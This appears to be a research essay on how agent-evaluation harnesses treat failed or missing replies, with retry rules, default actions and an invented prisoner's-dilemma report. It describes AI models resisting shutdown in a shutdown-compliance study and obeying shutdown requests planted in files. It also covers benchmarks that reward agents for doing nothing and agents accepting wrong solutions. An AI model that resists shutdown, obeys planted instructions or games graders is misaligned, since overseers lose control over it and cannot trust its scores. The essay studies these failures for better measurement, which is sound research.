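### When to rerun

A rerun makes the most sense when the failure had nothing to do with the model. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes software that decides shipment cases, mostly by fixed rules. In one experiment, the software sent 13.5 percent of cases to a language model, but every call returned the same server error, so the software passed those cases by default. The team noticed that none of the calls had succeeded, corrected a network setting and repeated the experiment.

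Refusals and truncated replies partly reflect the model, so rerunning them selectively can bias the result. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* avoids this with a fixed rule. The harness could repeat a request once, with the same input, after a network error, timeout or server error, and the study capped repeats at 5 percent of its planned calls. It kept refused, truncated and unreadable replies without rerunning them.

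A rerun may also differ from the original in ways the team can't control. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* replaced four trials that met its exclusion criteria, such as five consecutive turns without a valid response. The replacements used the same prompts and model names but ran one after another instead of in batches. The team also couldn't verify that the provider was still running the same model version. A published dataset should therefore mark rerun episodes and keep the originals.

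### What published simulations report

Researchers who simulate populations of interacting individuals, such as animals or traders, often describe their models using the ODD protocol, a standard outline introduced in 2006. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) extend it to simulations that use language models. Five of their items cover how a model's reply becomes an action. They also reviewed 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026 to see whether someone could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked material without guessing. The last column below shows how often the answer was clearly no. The totals vary because they left out items that did not apply or that they could not verify.

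| Item | What authors should state | Undetermined in |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Exactly how the harness extracts an answer | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Validity | What makes a readable answer invalid | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Retry policy | Number of retries, changes to the prompt and the final fallback | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| Failure action | What the harness does and what other agents see | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Failure rate | How often failures occurred | 25 of 27 (93%) |

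None of the 27 simulations fully specified its retry policy, failure action or failure rate, but 22 fully specified which information went into the prompt.

One person did all the scoring with a new rubric and no second reader checked the scores, so Downes and colleagues call their overall figure indicative. A second reader would probably change some scores, but overturning a result of 25 out of 27 would take many changes. However, the review shows only that papers omit failure rates, and the rates may often have been low.

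Some developers publish part of this information. Starting with its Nemotron 3 Nano model, the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes the full configuration of its tests, including prompts and scoring. In *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, a talk about evaluation at NVIDIA, Chlebus asks whether a test scores truncated and empty responses as zero or drops them. A configuration file can show which rule a test uses, but readers need the results to see how often the harness applied it.

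### Changing the rule in a naming game

Downes and colleagues also tested whether the failure rule could change a result. They rebuilt an experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which 24 agents repeatedly meet in random pairs and choose between two names, M and Q. Both agents gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. The population gradually settles on one name. All the agents in the new version were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

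In the standard version, the harness retried an unreadable reply up to three times before choosing a name at random. In the alternative, it chose at random immediately. The population settled on M in 7 of 20 runs under each rule, after an average of about 16 rounds with retries and 15 without.

The default-action rule made no visible difference because the harness rarely used it. Across all eight versions of the experiment, only 127 of about 32,000 calls failed (0.4 percent), or less than one per run on average. The test therefore provides little evidence about a harness that supplies a quarter of the moves. With only 20 runs per version, it could also have missed a moderate effect, since the 95 percent interval for each result runs from 18 to 57 percent.

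Changing the point of view in the prompt also had a large effect. The standard prompt asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When the prompt addressed the model as the player instead, the population settled on M in all 20 runs. Downes and colleagues conclude that authors should focus their effort on the choices that affect results. Readers can judge the parsing rule to be a low priority only because the paper reports the failure rate.

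That 0.4 percent is the share of failed calls, which is higher than the share of default actions. In seven of the eight versions, a failed call led to a retry, so the harness supplied a default only if all four attempts failed.

### What to publish

A methods section should state the default rule, the retry rule, and whether defaults are shown to other players and in later prompts as ordinary choices. The results section should give the number and share of actions that were defaults for each model, condition and stage of the episode, and the causes of the failures that led to them. It should also report each rate twice, once from all recorded actions and once from valid actions only. Publishing the raw outputs lets readers check these figures.

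Pu and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, give a simple formula for the rate:

FallbackRate = *N*fallback / *N*decision

Here *N*fallback is the number of decisions that a fixed rule made in the model's place, and *N*decision is the number that the system asked the model to make. In Pu and Zhou's system, a language model chooses which risk-control rule should manage an investment portfolio, and it reviews that choice only at intervals. Dividing by all trading days instead of *N*decision would understate the rate, because on most days the system doesn't ask the model for a decision.

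A blank field should not count as zero. Pu and Zhou's system has a penalty for risk-control rules that produce errors, but the error rates were left blank in the reported runs, so the penalty was always zero. Pu and Zhou disclose this; otherwise, a reader could take the zeros as evidence that no errors had occurred.

*PsyBer-Agent* reports separate rates for its two fallbacks, with the language model making about 0.6 percent of decisions and the random rule 0.04 percent. These are averages over large runs and don't show whether the random actions clustered in particular tasks. Between 5 and 9 percent of the tasks in runs of 100,000 or more did not finish successfully, a much larger loss than the random actions. The runs also used about 10,000 tokens per task, which suggests that the language model was used more than the 0.6 percent implies. A paper therefore needs to define what it counts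 as a fallback and report unfinished episodes separately.

Breaking failures down by cause shows what needs fixing. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), which describes a system in which language models grade other agents, lists 414 failures in its evaluation software separately from the agents' scores. Content filters caused 220 of them, unreadable JSON 187, login errors 6, and something else 1, so a better parser would have addressed fewer than half. Calculating failure rates would also require the total number of calls.

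### A sample report

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two models each play 200 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat program. In half of the games, the players exchange messages before each round. The methods section might say:

"After an unusable reply, the harness repeated the same prompt once, with a limit of 4,096 tokens on each attempt. If the second reply was also unusable, the harness entered 'defect' and presented it as the model's own move, both to the opponent and in all later prompts."

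| Model | Messages | Rounds | Decisions | Answered on retry | Defaults | Model cooperated | As-recorded rate | Valid-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1–5 | 500 | 4 | 5 (1%) | 446 | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| A | No | 6–10 | 500 | 9 | 15 (3%) | 432 | 86.4% | 89.1% |
| A | Yes | 1–5 | 500 | 14 | 20 (4%) | 430 | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| A | Yes | 6–10 | 500 | 31 | 120 (24%) | 323 | 64.6% | 85.0% |
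| B | No | 1–5 | 500 | 1 | 0 (0%) | 410 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| B | No | 6–10 | 500 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 400 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| B | Yes | 1–5 | 500 | 2 | 0 (0%) | 405 | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| B | Yes | 6–10 | 500 | 3 | 5 (1%) | 396 | 79.2% | 80.0% |

A second table, also invented, gives the causes and the number of games affected.

| Model | Messages | Games with a default | Token limit | Unreadable | Refusal | Server error | Cooperation in games without defaults |
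|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 14 of 100 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 774 of 860 (90.0%) |
| A | Yes | 38 of 100 | 118 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 558 of 620 (90.0%) |
| B | No | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 810 of 1,000 (81.0%) |
| B | Yes | 2 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 789 of 980 (80.5%) |

The harness supplied 165 of the experiment's 4,000 decisions, or about 4 percent. This overall rate is misleading because 120 of the 165 were made for model A in the last five rounds of games with messages, where the harness made almost a quarter of that model's moves.

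In those late rounds, A's as-recorded cooperation rate is 22 points lower with messages than without, but its valid-only rate is just 4 points lower. Most of the apparent effect of messages therefore comes from the default rule. The remaining 4 points could be A's response to an opponent that was retaliating for a default. In games without any default, A cooperated 90 percent of the time with or without messages, which fits that explanation, though those games may have been easier.

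Counting the default actions also hides a difference between the models. Over all rounds and both conditions, the as-recorded rates are 82 percent for A and 81 percent for B, but the valid-only rates are 89 percent for A and 81 percent for B.

Treating every move in an affected game as unknown gives a worst-case range that holds even though the opponent reacts to defaults. With messages, A made 558 cooperative moves in the 62 games without a default. The other 38 games could have contained from 0 to 380 more, so if A had always answered, its cooperation rate would have been between 55.8 and 93.8 percent. Without messages, the range is 77.4 to 91.4 percent. These ranges overlap, so the experiment can't show whether messages make A less cooperative.

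The token limit caused 118 of A's 140 defaults in games with messages, so the team should repeat that condition with a higher limit. Server errors in two games caused all five of B's defaults, so the team can just rerun those two games.

### Is there an acceptable share?

Researchers already set several limits on defaults and failures. Han and colleagues flagged any run of their prisoner's dilemma in which more than 2 percent of decisions were defaults. Pechon-Elkins and Chun left a model out of a game's ratings if fewer than half of its moves were valid. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* allows failure rates to differ by at most one percentage point between the conditions it compares.

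The share of default actions a study can tolerate depends on the size of the effect, so no single limit suits every study. If decisions don't affect one another and the harness supplies the same fixed default for 2 percent of them in each of two conditions, the defaults can change the gap between the recorded rates by at most 2 points. A change of that size hardly matters if the gap is 30 points, but it could account for all of a 1-point gap.

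In a repeated game, a single default action can change the rest of the episode, so limiting the share of decisions that are defaults offers little protection. Limiting the share of episodes that contain a default works better, because if that share is 3 percent, the average rate per episode can be off by at most 3 percentage points.

A fixed limit is still useful for deciding when to check the logs. It has to apply to each model and condition separately, and in long games to each stage as well. The invented experiment would pass a 5 percent limit overall, even though one row is at 24 percent. A team could also get below a limit by adding retries, which is another reason to report how many answers came from a retry.

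### The burden on authors

Some researchers may object that this is too much to ask, especially of a small team with a short paper. The complete *ODD+LLM* protocol has 15 items for the main model call alone. Downes and colleagues say that documenting their own study took one configuration file and a results section. They have not measured how much work it takes other authors, or shown that the protocol helps anyone rebuild a simulation.

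Reporting default actions takes much less work than the full protocol. If no default actions occurred, one sentence is enough, such as "The harness supplied 0 of 4,000 decisions." The longer tables are necessary only when failures were common enough to affect the results, and a script can produce them from the log. Raw outputs are harder to publish because they can be large or contain private material, but a team can release the counts without them.

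A more serious risk is that authors will fill in the form without measuring anything. The documentation for the software in *Trace2Policy* used to state that a language model handled "<1%" of cases. When the team checked the version in use, the figure was zero, because a rule now decided every case before it could reach the model. The team's test script did not log calls to the model, so the team had to infer which cases had reached the model in its experiment from the reason recorded with each decision.

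## What such results say about ability, tendencies and safety

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes between capability and propensity, either of which a test can measure. A model has a *capability* if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried, and a *propensity* if it tends to behave in a certain way. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but refuse to give the explanation. Default actions distort claims about capability and claims about propensity differently, and claims about safety often depend on both.

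### Ability

When a test has right answers, it is reasonable to count a missing answer as wrong. The score shows how often the model delivered a correct answer under the conditions of the test. It is a lower limit on the model's ability, because the model might have scored higher with a higher token limit or a better parser. A lower limit is a cautious figure for someone buying a product, but an incautious one in a test of dangerous abilities. A model that scores zero because it ran out of tokens while writing a cyberattack looks safer than it may be.

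If a default action can earn credit, the score is no longer a lower limit on the agent's ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, the customer-service test that HAL used. They tested an agent on τ-bench that returned only empty responses. It passed 6 percent of the retail tasks and 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o.

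The empty agent did well because some simulated customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the rule and refuse, but it can pass just by leaving the bookings database unchanged, as in the tasks that only require looking something up. WebArena, a test of website use, had a similar flaw. On tasks with the correct answer "N/A", the language model used for grading accepted an empty reply.

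On such a test, a model can score higher by failing to respond. Suppose a model passes 30 percent of the airline tasks when it responds, but goes silent in half of its episodes. If the silent episodes are typical of the test and the grader scores them all, the model passes 38 percent of the silent episodes, and its overall score rises from 30 to 34 percent.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists several models with airline scores below 38 percent, including GPT-5 at 30 percent, o3 at 20 percent and DeepSeek R1 at 10 percent. These scores came from the Generalist harness, which stored ungraded episodes as failures, so the models were not necessarily worse than an agent that does nothing. On this benchmark, an agent that took no action could pass or get a zero, depending on whether the grader ran.

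Developers have fixed part of the problem. The audit team released a patch, described in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38 percent. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, also revised airline, retail and telecom tasks for a new version, τ³-bench. Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, dates that version to March 18, 2026. But according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), its airline tasks kept the same two checks, on the final database and on any required output. A task that calls for no change and no particular output can therefore still reward an agent that does nothing. A language model now also judges statements about the conversation in the retail domain, but in only 40 of the 114 tasks.

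Refusal is still the right answer for many tasks in the later versions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a comparison of grading methods, used the benchmark partly because grading the outcome and grading the behaviour can give different verdicts on these tasks. A separate pass rate for tasks that require a change to the database would help, since an agent that does nothing should score zero on those.

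### Tendencies

Tests of cooperation, deception or escalation have no wrong answers, so a missing answer can't simply be marked wrong. Kimi K2 looked ruthless in one of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games and honest in another only because the harness supplied a different default action in each.

A claim that a model has a tendency is a prediction about what it will do in new circumstances. The harness supplies the default action, so that action helps predict only what the same harness will do the next time a reply is missing.

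Suppose a model plays a government in a simulated crisis, and the harness enters "take no action" when the model fails to answer. A model that often fails to answer will look peaceful. If the harness instead repeats the model's previous order, and that order was an attack, the same failures will make the model look persistently aggressive.

Missing replies can still be evidence of a tendency. If a model answers every question except those that ask it to betray a partner, it may be reluctant to betray one, but the researcher has to rule out other causes, such as longer reasoning on those questions. Entering "cooperate" or "defect" as a default would hide the pattern of missing replies.

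Removing the default actions may leave too few decisions to support any conclusion. Kimi K2's six remaining decisions in the main bluffing games, for example, are far too few to show whether it tends to bluff.

### A safety test with missing answers

A model that returns nothing in a safety test often appears to behave well, because it doesn't leak a password or attack a server. A harness that records the lack of a response as restraint can therefore hide a risk. In a test of whether agents obey an order to stop, however, it is unclear how to interpret the lack of a response.

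In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) built such a test from recordings of agents working on programming tasks. They cut each recording off partway through, added a shutdown request and gave the result to a model. The design had 63,000 trials, with seven models each receiving six versions of the request at ten points in 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask the harness to check the request's digital signature. The harness carried out no further work on the task, so the test measured what the models tried to do, not whether a running program shut down.

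A model was scored as resisting if it put off stopping, refused to stop or tried to continue the task. Trials in which it neither stopped nor resisted, for example because its reply was empty, stayed in the total as a third outcome. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column is a share of all planned trials, and the others are shares of the trials that remained after exclusions.

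| Model | Resisted | Stopped | Neither | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 14.4% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 20.0% | 3.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |

The excluded responses make up 2.36 percent of the total, or about 495 of 21,000. Each contained one of the four permitted actions and no other commands, but lacked a required field stating whether the task was complete. If the action was a signature check, the missing field prevented the check, and the model had no chance to make its final decision.

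Kimi K3 resisted in 3.9 percent of the trials that remained after these replies were excluded. Counting all the excluded replies as compliance would lower the rate to 3.6 percent, and counting them all as resistance would raise it to 11.5 percent. The same calculation gives DeepSeek a range of 8.2 to 11.3 percent. DeepSeek probably resisted more often than Kimi, but the published rates alone are not enough to prove it.

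Reading the excluded replies would narrow these ranges. A reply that named "stop" or "refuse" contains a decision even if a field is missing, so only the requests for a signature check leave the outcome unknown.

The trials with neither outcome matter more than the exclusions for some models. DeepSeek resisted in 8.5 percent of trials but stopped in only 71.5 percent, so subtracting its resistance rate from 100 would overstate its compliance by 20 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 never resisted, yet it failed to stop in 6.1 percent of trials. In real use, the effect of an empty reply would depend on the harness. A harness that ends the run at that point would shut the agent down, while the standard agent in UK AISI's Inspect, which automatically sends a message to proceed, could set it working again.

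How these replies are counted also changes a comparison within the study. In a version without signature checks, Biyani and colleagues counted every reply other than a stop as resistance. They reported that DeepSeek resisted in 8.5 percent of trials with the checks and 6.7 percent without. Applying the same strict rule to both versions would raise the rate with the checks to 28.5 percent, which means DeepSeek stopped much more often without them. For Claude Fable 5, the published rate rose from 0 to 23 percent when the checks were removed, but under the same rule it would rise from 6.1 to 23 percent. The version without checks also used one point in each recording instead of ten, so the two versions differ in more than the checks.

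If a harness takes an action by default when the model hasn't chosen one, the results can show a risk that didn't come from the model. If a harness treated every reply without a decision as an attempt to keep working, DeepSeek's resistance rate would more than triple, from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. The scoring rule for Terminal-Bench can cause a smaller error of this kind, because it can count a command that only tells the terminal to wait as continued work.

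Making "stop" the default would not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during a task. Obeying these requests was a mistake, because anyone could have planted them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials, while Qwen never stopped and gave no shutdown decision in any trial. If the harness had entered "stop" whenever it found no decision, all 32 of Qwen's trials would have been failures instead of successes.

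### The model or the whole system?

Researchers disagree about what an agent test should measure. Some argue that a model and its harness should be judged together, because nobody uses a model without a harness. On this view, a default action should count toward the score because the user bears its consequences.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, recommend comparing pairs of harness and model instead of models alone. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on the same 50 programming tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, which could be chance with so few tasks. But the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens, but it would still matter to a developer who pays by the token.

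The kind of failure also depended on the harness. In OpenHands, 14 of 100 runs ended with the agent accepting a wrong solution, while no runs in Goose or OpenCode did. Vats and Golev describe Goose as giving its user an honest "I cannot do this". Both models showed this pattern, so a researcher who tested one in Goose and the other in OpenHands could easily conclude that one model was more honest when the harnesses had caused the difference.

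Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a similar argument about safety tests, many of which describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. An agent in real use receives far more information, has more possible actions and sees their consequences, so they argue that the model's answers are a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. They call their evidence preliminary. Their argument is a good reason to test a model inside a harness, but the actions the harness supplies still aren't evidence about the model.

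The opposing view is that a claim about a model has to rest on decisions the model made. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, state this as a condition:

*D*claimed ⊆ *D*model

If researchers claim that a benchmark measures certain decisions by the model, but the harness makes any of them, the researchers must either give those decisions back to the model or describe the score as a result for the whole system.

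They tested this on ComtradeBench, their own benchmark, in which an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the rest. They compared three levels of harness control.

| Level | What the harness does | What the model decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, downloads every page, cleans and submits the records | Almost nothing | Seven models submitted identical, correct records |
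| L1 | Downloads pages and writes the final file | Whether to retry or skip after an error | No model skipped in 120 episodes |
| L2 | Only passes on the model's tool calls | Everything | Average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 for eight models |

On the benchmark's original leaderboard, which used L0, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. These scores came from the harness. The original grader made this harder to notice because it checked the form of the records but not whether they were correct, so an invented set of records scored as well as the true one.

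Leaving a decision to the model isn't always enough for a test to tell models apart. In L1, every model made the same choice every time.

In these terms, a harness with a default rule changes level during an episode. The model decides when its reply is usable, as at L2, and otherwise the harness decides, as at L0. The default share is the fraction of decisions made at L0.

However, the harness still affects scores at L2. Llama 3.3 70B fetched about 83 percent of the records at L1 but submitted none at L2, where it had to write them all out again. On a task with 750 records, writing them out took more tokens than the limit allowed, and no model scored above 0.13. Giving the model more to do can bring back the token-limit failures that cause default actions.

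Zhang and colleagues also ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one and 0.400 in another on the same 15 retail tasks. The harnesses handle errors differently, and a malformed tool call ends the episode in one but not in another. But each score came from a single run, and when the team repeated one of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 tests with the same settings, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. The experiment is too small to show how much the harness affects scores.

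Evaluators who judge the whole system can include default actions in a product's score, provided that customers will get the same default rule. They can't conclude from those actions that the model cooperates, lies or obeys. A harness that shuts an agent down after an empty reply is a real safeguard, and the company that built it can take credit for it, but the protection is lost when someone runs the same model in a harness without that rule.

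Even a buyer who cares only about the product needs to know how many decisions the model made and how many were harness defaults. A company may be able to remove most defaults by raising a token limit, but it may have to replace a model that makes bad decisions.

### Questions for a result with no default share

Many papers give none of the figures that the previous section recommends publishing. A reader can still ask:

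- What would an agent score if it never answered? The task rules are sometimes enough to work this out. If the answer is close to the published score, the score says little about ability.
- What does the harness enter when a reply is missing, and is that the behaviour the paper reports? A finding that a model is passive deserves more suspicion if the default is to do nothing.
- Do the outcomes add up to 100 percent, and does the number of decisions match the design? In ShutdownMod, adding the rates for resisting and stopping reveals that a fifth of DeepSeek's trials had neither outcome.
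- Does the unusual model also reason at length, refuse often or struggle with formats? If so, defaults may explain why it stands out.
- How large would the default share have to be to explain the result? For separate decisions, it would have to be at least as large as the gap in one of the groups, but in a repeated game a handful of defaults could be enough.
- Is the claim about the model, or about the model in this harness? Without a default share, only the second is safe, and a reader who wants to use the first should ask the authors for the raw outputs.
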